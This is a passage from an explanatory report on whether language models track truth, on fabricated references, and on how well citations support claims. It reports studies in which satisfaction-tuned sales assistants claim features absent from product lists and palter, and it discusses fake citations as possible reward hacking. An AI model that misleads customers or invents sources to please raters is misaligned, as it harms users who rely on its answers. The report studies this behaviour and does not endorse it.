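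### Three claims about indifference

People who call a language model indifferent to truth may mean that its training objective does not include truth, that it has no internal state that tracks truth, or that its output does not vary with truth. Hicks and colleagues shift between these claims, but each depends on different evidence.

The claim about training is correct for the pretraining loss but false for fine-tuning where a program checks answers against known correct ones. Fine-tuning on human ratings falls in between, depending on how well the raters know or check the facts.

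Even if the training objective ignores truth, the network may have a state that tracks it, just as Othello-GPT developed a state that tracks the board, which was not part of its objective. The experiments on truth directions and on signals for known names make it hard to argue that language models have no such state, although a supposed truth direction may track only what people tend to believe.

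The claim about output matters most to a user who can't check the answer. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, gives the example of a friend who wants everyone to think he is an insomniac. If he always understates how long he sleeps and says he slept three hours, we can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and picks three because it sounds low, his answer gives us no information about how long he slept. Landes thinks a model's statements are like this second answer. He recommends using them only as suggestions about things we can verify for ourselves, such as whether a piece of code works or a moral argument is good.

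That is sensible advice, but the comparison is too pessimistic. In the recall test in the previous section, the great majority of Gemini 4 Carbon's definite answers were right, so its answers are strong evidence about the facts. Whether a model chooses to answer can also be informative, since GPT-5-mini did much better on the questions it chose to answer than on the extra ones it had to guess at.

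### An index of bullshit

A model might also have an internal state that tracks the truth but produce statements that don't match it. This would be closer to what Frankfurt had in mind than a model with no such state. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this mismatch in *Machine Bullshit*.

In their main experiment, a language model acts as a sales assistant for an online shop. A customer who can see only the prices of three products asks which of them has a certain feature. The assistant has a list of the products' features in its context. The researchers varied the cheapest product's entry, so that the feature was listed as present, listed as absent, or left out.

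To estimate the model's belief, they asked it separately whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. They call this p. To classify what the assistant had told the customer, they used another language model as a judge. The claim, y, is 1 if the assistant said the feature was present and 0 if it said it was absent. The bullshit index is

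BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief when the assistant claims that the feature is present, μ₀ is the average when it claims the opposite, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of positive claims. The quantity r is the correlation between belief and claim. Because the formula ignores the sign of r, a consistent liar scores as low as an honest speaker. This fits Frankfurt's account, since both speakers base what they say on what they believe.

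Suppose a model gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having a feature. If it tells customers that the first two have the feature and the others don't, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it makes the opposite claims, r is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01. If it claims that only the first and last have the feature, r is 0 and the index is 1.

Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after fine-tuning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The assistant's claims changed even more noticeably. For Llama 3 8B, this is how often it told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature:

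| What the product list says about the feature | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one example, the customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the list didn't say whether the cheapest one had it. Before fine-tuning, the assistant said this was unclear. Afterwards, it claimed that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest. Customers evidently liked such answers, since more than 80 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses received the top satisfaction rating.

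Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the assistant's claims followed the product list. They used Cramér's V, a statistic that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after fine-tuning, so the assistant became much less responsive to the facts but not wholly indifferent to them.

### How far to trust the belief estimate

According to Liang and colleagues, fine-tuning made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it made it confused about the truth. This interpretation depends on p being a good measure of what the model believes, and they acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The answer "1" or "2" is also output, so the fine-tuning could have changed it along with the sales talk, much as reinforcement learning worsened GPT-4's calibration. The belief question also has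 no "not stated" option, so a model with no information about a feature still has to choose between yes and no.

A probe trained to read truth from the model's activations would provide a partly independent check, though it might detect something other than truth. The best evidence in the study is the results in the table, which don't depend on the belief estimate because the researchers wrote the product lists and knew what information the assistant had.

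The index can also rise even when a model's claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. Suppose the model with the four products becomes less cautious and claims that all of them have the feature except the one at 0.1. Its claims still follow a strict rule based on its beliefs, but its index has risen from 0.01 to 0.35. The lower standard for making a claim is bad for the customer, but it isn't indifference to the truth. Some of the increase after fine-tuning may also come from a lower standard.

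Liang and colleagues also report index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would make both almost completely indifferent. These figures are much less convincing. They come from a different set of scenarios, which test whether the assistant discloses a drawback it knows about, such as the high risk of an investment fund. A model that believed in every drawback and disclosed nearly all of them could also score close to 1, because its beliefs would hardly vary, leaving little for its claims to correlate with. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the paper gives a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, which the formula would turn into an index of 0.52 rather than 0.952.

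The fine-tuning experiment is good evidence that rewarding customers' immediate satisfaction can weaken the connection between a model's claims and the facts it has, but it doesn't show that all training on human ratings does so. The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024, and a rater who knew what was on the product list would presumably have rated the false claims lower.

### Misleading with true statements

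Some researchers look for bullshit in the wording of a text. *The BS-Meter* (2024) describes a detector trained on ChatGPT's output and then applied to human writing, to see whether people already produced the same kind of sloppy language. Such a detector can find empty prose, but Frankfurt's definition concerns how a statement came about, which could differ between the two tour guides even if they gave the same date in the same words.

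Liang and colleagues also had a language model look for four rhetorical faults: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. All four became more common in the shop after fine-tuning. The model's labels are less reliable than the comparison with the product lists, because people given similar labelling tasks agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, though the model matched the majority's verdict in 70 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the fault.

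Paltering increased the most, by 57.8 percent, and the associated loss to customers nearly doubled. In one of the paper's examples, a customer insists on a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The fine-tuned assistant recommends the cheapest model on the list, saying it "may meet your requirement", and praises its price and bagless design, both of which match the list. It doesn't mention that the list gives no filter type for that model, or that another model definitely has the filter and costs $34 more.

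## References to works that do not exist

When a language model cites a paper, the citation implies that the paper exists. This is easier to check than most claims because databases index most of what scholars publish. Researchers have therefore been able to count invented references across millions of published papers and in the output of models they tested.

### How a model assembles a reference

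Without a search tool, a model generates a reference as it does any other text, one token at a time. If the topic is a narrow kind of surgery, the surnames of surgeons who write about it become likely. After those names, the model is likely to generate a title made of the field's usual terms, a journal that prints such articles, and a recent year. This process doesn't check whether anyone published an article with all of these details.

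Most plausible combinations of first author, journal and year match no real article. Suppose 200 surgeons write about a topic in 20 journals over five years, which allows 20,000 combinations. If they published 1,000 articles, at least 95 percent of the combinations match none of them. A model that has stored the details of a real article can give them a higher probability than the rest, but a model that is guessing will usually pick a combination that belongs to no article.

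CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 cancer journal paper on surgical techniques for urinary diversion were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the narrow topic, named real urologists as authors, and gave 2023 or 2024 as the year. Nobody has established which software, if any, produced the list, but we would expect this pattern from a process that makes each part of a reference plausible separately.

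Language models make similar errors with identifiers. PubMed, the main index of medical research, gives each article a number called a PMID, and an invented number often belongs to another article. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a model that gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart with the PMID of an orthodontics paper.

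Maxim Topaz, who led that study at Columbia University, told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI tool he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fake citation. The citation got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

### Two audits of the published literature

In May 2026, Topaz and his co-authors published an audit in *The Lancet* of 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the team checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier (PMID), which excluded 23 percent of all references. Their software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its PMID, filtered out harmless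 mismatches, and searched four databases for the remaining titles. The team classified a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of them.

About one in every 24,000 references checked was fabricated, for a total of 4,046 in 2,810 papers. The rate was flat through 2023 and rose steeply from mid-2024. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

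The second audit produced much higher figures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2020 to 2025 in three preprint repositories (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central. They searched for every title, whether or not the reference had an identifier. Some real references fail to match because of formatting problems or because no database lists the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of unmatched references from before language models were widely used as a baseline, and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references in arXiv, 0.21 percent in bioRxiv, 1.91 percent in SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated citations from 2025.

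The rates for PubMed Central in late 2025 are a fairer comparison than that number divided by 111 million, because the 111 million references span almost six years and include only a sample of PubMed Central. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter, and checked an average of about 39 references per paper.

| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central only |
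|---|---|---|
| References examined | 97.1 million, all with a PMID | 19.2 million, with or without one |
| What counts | Title absent from four databases, after filtering | Unmatched titles above the earlier baseline |
| Rate in late 2025 | about 0.013% (1 in 7,700) | 0.27% (1 in 370, in August) |

The second rate is about 20 times the first. Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PMID. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that publishers or the archive usually add PMIDs by matching references to PubMed. If so, a reference to an invented article will often have no PMID, and the *Lancet* audit would count only the invented references that the matching software had linked to the wrong article. Both audits could be right if, by late 2025,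 a little over 1 percent of references without a PMID were fabricated.

A later audit by Topaz's team had a similar restriction and a similarly low result. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that the team checked 21.6 million references in science and engineering papers, all with a digital object identifier (DOI), and classified 1,135 (about one in 19,000) as fabricated.

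The two main audits also make different kinds of error. The *Lancet* team estimated that 91 percent of the references it flagged were fabricated, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed. Its count is therefore close to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably nearer the true total, but it depends on a stable baseline. If ordinary matching failures in PubMed Central had risen by 0.1 percentage points since 2022, for instance because authors were citing more works that databases had not yet indexed, more than a third of the excess there would be unrelated to language models.

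### How much of the rise is due to language models

The *Lancet* paper and Zhao and colleagues both rely partly on timing to link the rise in nonexistent references to language models. The *Lancet* paper argues that the effect should appear from mid-2024, because language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers take 100 to 200 days to be published after submission. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a delay of 200 days would put the rise in mid-2023, so the argument holds only if most authors started using language models well after that release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that gather citations automatically, rather than the earlier use of chatbots to improve prose.

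More direct evidence comes from arXiv, where estimated use of language models in abstracts correlated with the rate of hallucinated citations across subfields (r = 0.44). Individual papers showed the same pattern. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since careless authors might both use chatbots more and check their references less.

The *Lancet* article lists deliberate misconduct, changes in indexing and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) as other possible causes. In one surgical journal, the same two people co-authored 11 papers, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria, that contained a total of 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can use language models too, so these explanations overlap.

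### Affected papers and the people they credit

In the *Lancet* audit, 91 percent of affected papers had only one or two invented references, which suggests that authors accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. Invented references were 57 percent more common in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because guidelines for doctors often draw on reviews.

Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of nonexistent references in computer science and the social sciences, and among small teams. In arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central they had published 27 percent fewer. Rates were lower in the journals with the highest impact and higher in those with the lowest, with no clear trend in between.

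Some of the credited authors don't exist. When a name did match a real researcher, that person had on average 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than people credited in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common. Well-known researchers are probably credited more often because their names occur most often in text about their subjects, which makes a model most likely to produce them.

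Researchers may never learn that a paper has credited them with work they didn't do. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the professor Sarah S. Richardson describes her surprise when a journal editor contacted her about a hallucinated citation involving her work.

### What publishers and arXiv have done

At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the affected papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect. In September, it was investigating an editorial by the editors of one of its journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026).

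Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the invented work, and correct the others. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that such a citation can be misconduct when it functions as data. That applies most clearly to a review, where the cited studies are the evidence.

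arXiv has threatened authors with a one-year ban. As Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports, the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, and hallucinated references count as such evidence. Before the ban, arXiv's moderators already rejected a disproportionate share of papers with invented references, although they weren't systematically checking for them. Zhao and colleagues still estimate that 79 percent of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got through. Journals did no better with bioRxiv preprints, since 85 percent of the hallucinated references in them survived into the published versions.

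### Asking models for references without search

Audits of papers count only the mistakes that authors and editors did not remove. To measure how often models invent references, researchers have the models write text with references and then check the references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from short literature reviews written by ChatGPT. They found that 55 percent of those from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18 percent of those from GPT-4, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026).

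Newer models do not consistently make up fewer references. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models, and the share that did not match a real work ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5-mini to 57 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate, 49 percent. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones, which fits the idea that models make up references when the relevant works were rarely mentioned in their training data.

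Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and asked them to supply it. Overall, 55 percent of the responses were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 percent, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21 percent of its references were fabricated.

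Even models that usually named a real paper often got its details wrong:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those | Everything correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The usual mistake was to give the correct first author and invent the other authors. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the prompt required a complete reference and 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated one. The models rarely reproduced those fabrications and generally invented new ones.

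Whether the prompt asks for citations also matters. In Naser's study, no model gave a formal citation unless the prompt requested one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested open models at different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in fine-tuned models but not, on the whole, in models that had only been pretrained. The two effects differed by 48 percentage points with twelve models and 42 with fifteen.

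One explanation for invented references is that fine-tuning rewards answers that look well sourced, since raters seldom check whether a reference exists. Naboulsi trained a program to judge answers only by surface features of their citations, and it rated the fine-tuned models' output higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. The fine-tuned models may instead have cited more because they are better at following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi did not change the reward during training and so could not distinguish between these explanations.

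### Asking models that can search

Search seems to reduce hallucinated references a great deal, but the evidence is limited. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine AI tools on questions about surgery. Five, including two search products from Perplexity, gave no hallucinated references, while 34 percent of Grok 3's references were hallucinated.

A model that finds the right record can still miscopy it. In Szeider (2026), *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Using web search, it gave wrong details in 6.7 percent of cases. For example, it changed an author's name from Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad" and invented page numbers it couldn't find. It also failed to find 30 percent of the papers. When the model only had to choose a record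 in a bibliographic database, and software copied the record straight into a file, none of the details were wrong, but the model still chose the wrong paper in about 16 percent of cases.

### What a database lookup can miss

Searching for the title is a good way to catch a wholly invented work, but it misses errors in the other details. In the test of 26 models, 43 percent of responses had the title of a real paper and would have passed this check. Only 15 percent of all responses were correct in every detail, so about two thirds of those that passed contained an error. Checking only that the identifier works is no safer, because it may lead to an unrelated article. A good check compares the title, authors, journal, year and identifier with the same record.

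Lookups also wrongly flag some real references. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that the software had classified as hallucinated, it found that 8 were real.

Invented works can also enter the databases. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that they could not link to any real publication. Their audit accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so an invented article would have passed if enough authors had copied the reference. Even a reference that passes all these checks may cite a paper that doesn't support the claim.

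## Measuring whether a cited source supports the claim

Early studies mostly relied on people to compare each claim with its cited source. Language models now do much of this comparison, so researchers can check hundreds of thousands of citations, but the results depend on how accurately one model judges another's output.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A system has to supply a part P of a source along with its statement s. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

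Many statements need expanding before anyone can apply this test. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The expanded statement is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports this statement, even though it does not contain the number 25.

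In other cases, it is less clear how much a reader may infer. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. People with different background knowledge may therefore disagree about whether the source supports the claim.

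Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each output in two stages. The judges first said whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what an unclear sentence leaves out. They then read the source and decided whether it supported all the information in the output. An output failed if it had even one altered detail, misleading wording or missing context.

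The test does not measure whether the source is reliable or whether the statement is true, so a false date copied from a misprinted page is still attributable to that page.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers score an answer against this standard by splitting it into claims, pairing each claim with its citations, and judging each pair. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) treats each sentence as one claim. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) uses a language model to break medical answers into separate facts, leaving out remarks about the answer's own limitations. The judge can be a person, a language model with written instructions, or an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another.

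Gao and colleagues used an entailment model in ALCE, the first benchmark to score answers with citations automatically. Let C be the passages that a sentence s cites, and let φ(C, s) be 1 if s follows from those passages taken together and 0 if it doesn't. The citation recall of the sentence is

recall(s) = 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1, otherwise 0

Citation precision applies to each citation separately. A citation c scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not "irrelevant". It counts as irrelevant if

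φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

The passage on its own does not support the sentence, and the other passages support the sentence without it. The benchmark averages recall over sentences and precision over citations.

In this constructed example, an answer has five sentences and six citations, each to a different page:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
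| Work on the Eiffel Tower began in 1887. | Page 1 gives this year. | 1 | 1 |
| Its builders finished it a hundred years after the storming of the Bastille. | Page 2 dates the completion to 1889. Page 3 dates the storming to 1789. | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| It formed the entrance to the 1889 world's fair. | Page 4 describes it as the entrance. Page 5 mentions only that visitors to the fair climbed it. | 1 | 1 and 0 |
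| Maurice Koechlin and Émile Nouguier drew the first design in 1884. | Page 6 names both engineers but gives no year. | 0 | 0 |
| Painters give it a new coat about every seven years. | There is no citation. | 0 | none |

Three of the five sentences have a recall of 1, so citation recall is 60 percent. Four of the six citations have a precision of 1, so citation precision is 67 percent. Pages 2 and 3 both count as precise because neither is enough alone. Page 5 counts as irrelevant because page 4 is enough without it.

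A person might disagree about page 5, since it confirms that the tower stood at the fair. When Gao and colleagues had people score citations, a citation got credit for partial support as long as the sentence had full support overall. By that rule, precision in the example would be 83 percent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the entailment model can't recognise partial support and that this lowers the precision scores it produces.

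The scores can also improve without the answer getting better. Removing the citation to page 6 would raise precision to 80 percent, and deleting the last two sentences would raise recall to 100 percent. Gao and colleagues therefore measure correctness and fluency as well. They showed that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first search result and citing it, but that its answers would be unnaturally long or leave out much of what the user asked about.

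### Audits from 2023 to 2025

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is the best-known early audit. People checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to a wide range of questions, including some from Google users and Reddit. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers were fluent and seemed informative, so readers would have had little reason to suspect that so many sentences lacked full support.

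Gao and colleagues' experiments from the same year suggest that citations are much worse when a system adds them after writing the answer. With five retrieved passages in its context, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 74 percent on one set of factual questions. When it answered from memory and software then attached the most similar passage to each sentence, recall fell to 27 percent, although the answers were almost as accurate. On a set of "how" and "why" questions, the answers from memory were more accurate than those written with the passages in context, but their recall was only 16 percent. Many correct statements did not resemble any retrieved passage, so the software had nothing suitable to attach.

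In 2025, Kevin Wu and co-authors published the final version of the study that splits medical answers into facts. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and co-authors found that between 50 and 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements had no support. The first range is much higher partly because a whole response fails if one statement is unsupported.

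The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a similar study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 percent of the answers, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45 percent.

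### Search-augmented models in 2026

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) carried out a far larger audit in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. The questions came from 28 communities, such as medicine, law and personal finance, where answers require expertise and companies have an interest in influencing people. The models produced about 1.27 million citations, of which 761,495 could be fully evaluated.

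A language model rated each citing sentence from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reflected its source, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. By this measure, 30.6 percent of citations misreported their source. In most of these failures, the source did not contain the relevant content at all, and few citations were only partly supported.

Seo and colleagues also rated whether each source was of a suitable type for the subject. A personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this measure, 27.1 percent of citations failed. Only 8.0 percent of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but it misreported its sources 42.3 percent of the time. Claude Haiku misreported its sources less often, 12.3 percent of the time, but 30.1 percent of its citations were to unsuitable sources.

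Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off found in all ten models. The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than the number of citations suggests, because models from the same company behaved much alike. Differences between companies accounted for 88 percent of the variation in faithfulness and 96 percent of the variation in suitability, so the ten models are closer to five independent cases. These differences do suggest that the search engine behind a model strongly affects which sources it cites. Changing how the model reasons seems to affect mainly how it uses those sources. For example, Perplexity's reasoning model misreported 18.0 percent of its citations, compared with 34.1 percent for the company's standard model, but the two models chose unsuitable sources about equally often.

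Two systems can cite very different evidence for the same answer. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models gave the same answer. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs and misreported the source in between 80 and 100 percent of their citations.

Seo and colleagues call their failure rates conservative because their software could retrieve only 58.3 percent of the cited web addresses and failed most often on forums, which tend to be poor sources. This is a good reason to think they undercounted unsuitable sources, but a weaker reason to think they undercounted misreported ones. If a paywall or a later edit meant that their software received different text from what the search engine had retrieved, a faithful sentence would look invented.

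### Research agents that lose track of their sources

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by checking citations against the text each system logged while it worked. They studied deep research systems, in which several language models, known as agents, share the work of running many searches and writing a long report with citations. In a typical design, one agent summarises web pages, a second writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim can become separated from its citation each time material passes from one agent to the next.

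The researchers tested three of the highest-ranked open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Citation recall was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. They then traced each failed sentence back to where the error began. If the orchestrator's input supported the sentence and its citations, they checked the agent that had written that input, and repeated this until they found the source of the error.

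This revealed different causes for the low scores. In MS-Agent, only about 11 percent of the errors in final reports were statements that the agent's input did not support. Nearly all the errors that began with its orchestrator were citation mistakes, and some citations pointed to another agent's notes instead of a web page. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of the errors were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's errors are worse for a reader, because correcting the citations would not fix invented statistics.

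Agents that worked on one document at a time were much more reliable. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages contained errors in 0.9 percent of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0 percent for AI-Q's summaries of several pages at once. The two agents run different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to modify AI-Q. They gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of another agent's notes, and citation precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent on 50 tasks. Recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, but that improvement is less certain because the standard errors on recall were about 4 points.

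### Exact quotations that prove too little

If a system quoted its source word for word, a reader could check each claim without opening the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in medicine in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. The models had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation. A program checked whether the quotation occurred in the section, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a language model judged whether the quotation was enough to establish the claim.

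| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Quotation or other text in the sections supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted accurately, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one example, it advised telling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week. A busy doctor who saw an exact quotation from a guideline could easily assume it covered the timing too.

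Most of the missing evidence was in the sections that the answering model had received. The last column includes claims for which a language model could find the rest of the evidence there. The main problem for Opus 5 and Kimi K3 was therefore poor choice of quotations rather than invented advice. Opus 5 also wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and long sentences contain more details to support, but it scored lower even when the researchers compared sentences of similar length.

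These conditions are fairly favourable, since the researchers built the questions from the guidelines and made sure the relevant sections were available. However, the original instructions did not explicitly require each quotation to cover every point. When the researchers added that requirement, most models improved, but a gap remained.

Al Kalbani and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM on reading scientific papers. They gave each tool all 102 articles from an existing review of research on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. Each tool had to record how every article used the term and supply a quotation. All the quotations from Codex and Claude Code were exact, as were 94 of NotebookLM's 101.

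The tools were much worse at judging what the quotations showed. Eighty-four of the articles mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing. Claude Code classified 40 percent of these as discussing it substantially, NotebookLM 77 percent and Codex 79 percent. A literature review based on those records would cite real sentences from real articles but greatly exaggerate the amount of research on the subject.

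Smaller models may fail at an earlier step, choosing which passage to quote. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested two open models with 8 and 12 billion weights. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. On biomedical questions, the smaller model scored 58 for citing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right passages. The passage score compares the model's quotation with passages chosen in advance, so it can also penalise quoting a different passage that supports the claim equally well.

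### Answers and summaries from one document

When the user supplies only one document, the model doesn't have to choose which source to cite. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests this case with long documents. Several language models judge each answer. An answer passes only if it addresses the user's request and the document supports everything in it. The first condition prevents a model from scoring well with short, safe replies that don't help.

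Overgeneralisation is a common fault in answers of this kind. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models often turned a finding about the people in a study into a claim about people in general. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

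Zhang and colleagues counted related errors in their clinical answers, where a model applied a recommendation to more patients than the quotation did or made it stronger, for instance by changing "should" to "must". These were a minority of the failures. For Claude Opus 5, they were 49 of the roughly 400 claims that lacked full support, while 347 contained an added detail, such as the twelfth week of pregnancy. But quoting more of the source can't fix a recommendation applied to the wrong patients, while an added detail may well be correct and come from the next paragraph.

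### Wrong sources and missing citations

An answer can be faithful to its source and still repeat the source's mistake. This happened when Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the same three tools to write a synthesis of the 102 articles. One synthesis described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer of air, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. An entailment model would have marked the sentence as supported, and it took an expert in severe storms to notice the error.

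Seo and colleagues' ratings of source suitability partly address this weakness, but they apply to types of source and subject areas, not to individual pages. A mistaken page from an official institution would receive the same rating as an accurate one.

Claims without citations are harder to handle, because a researcher has to decide which of them needed one. Seo and colleagues scored only citations, so uncited sentences, including those in the 7.2 percent of responses with no citations at all, had no effect on the failure rate. Leaving claims out can change the result substantially. In Zhang and colleagues' study, quotations fully supported 44.1 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims that had a verified quotation, but 24.9 percent of all its claims.

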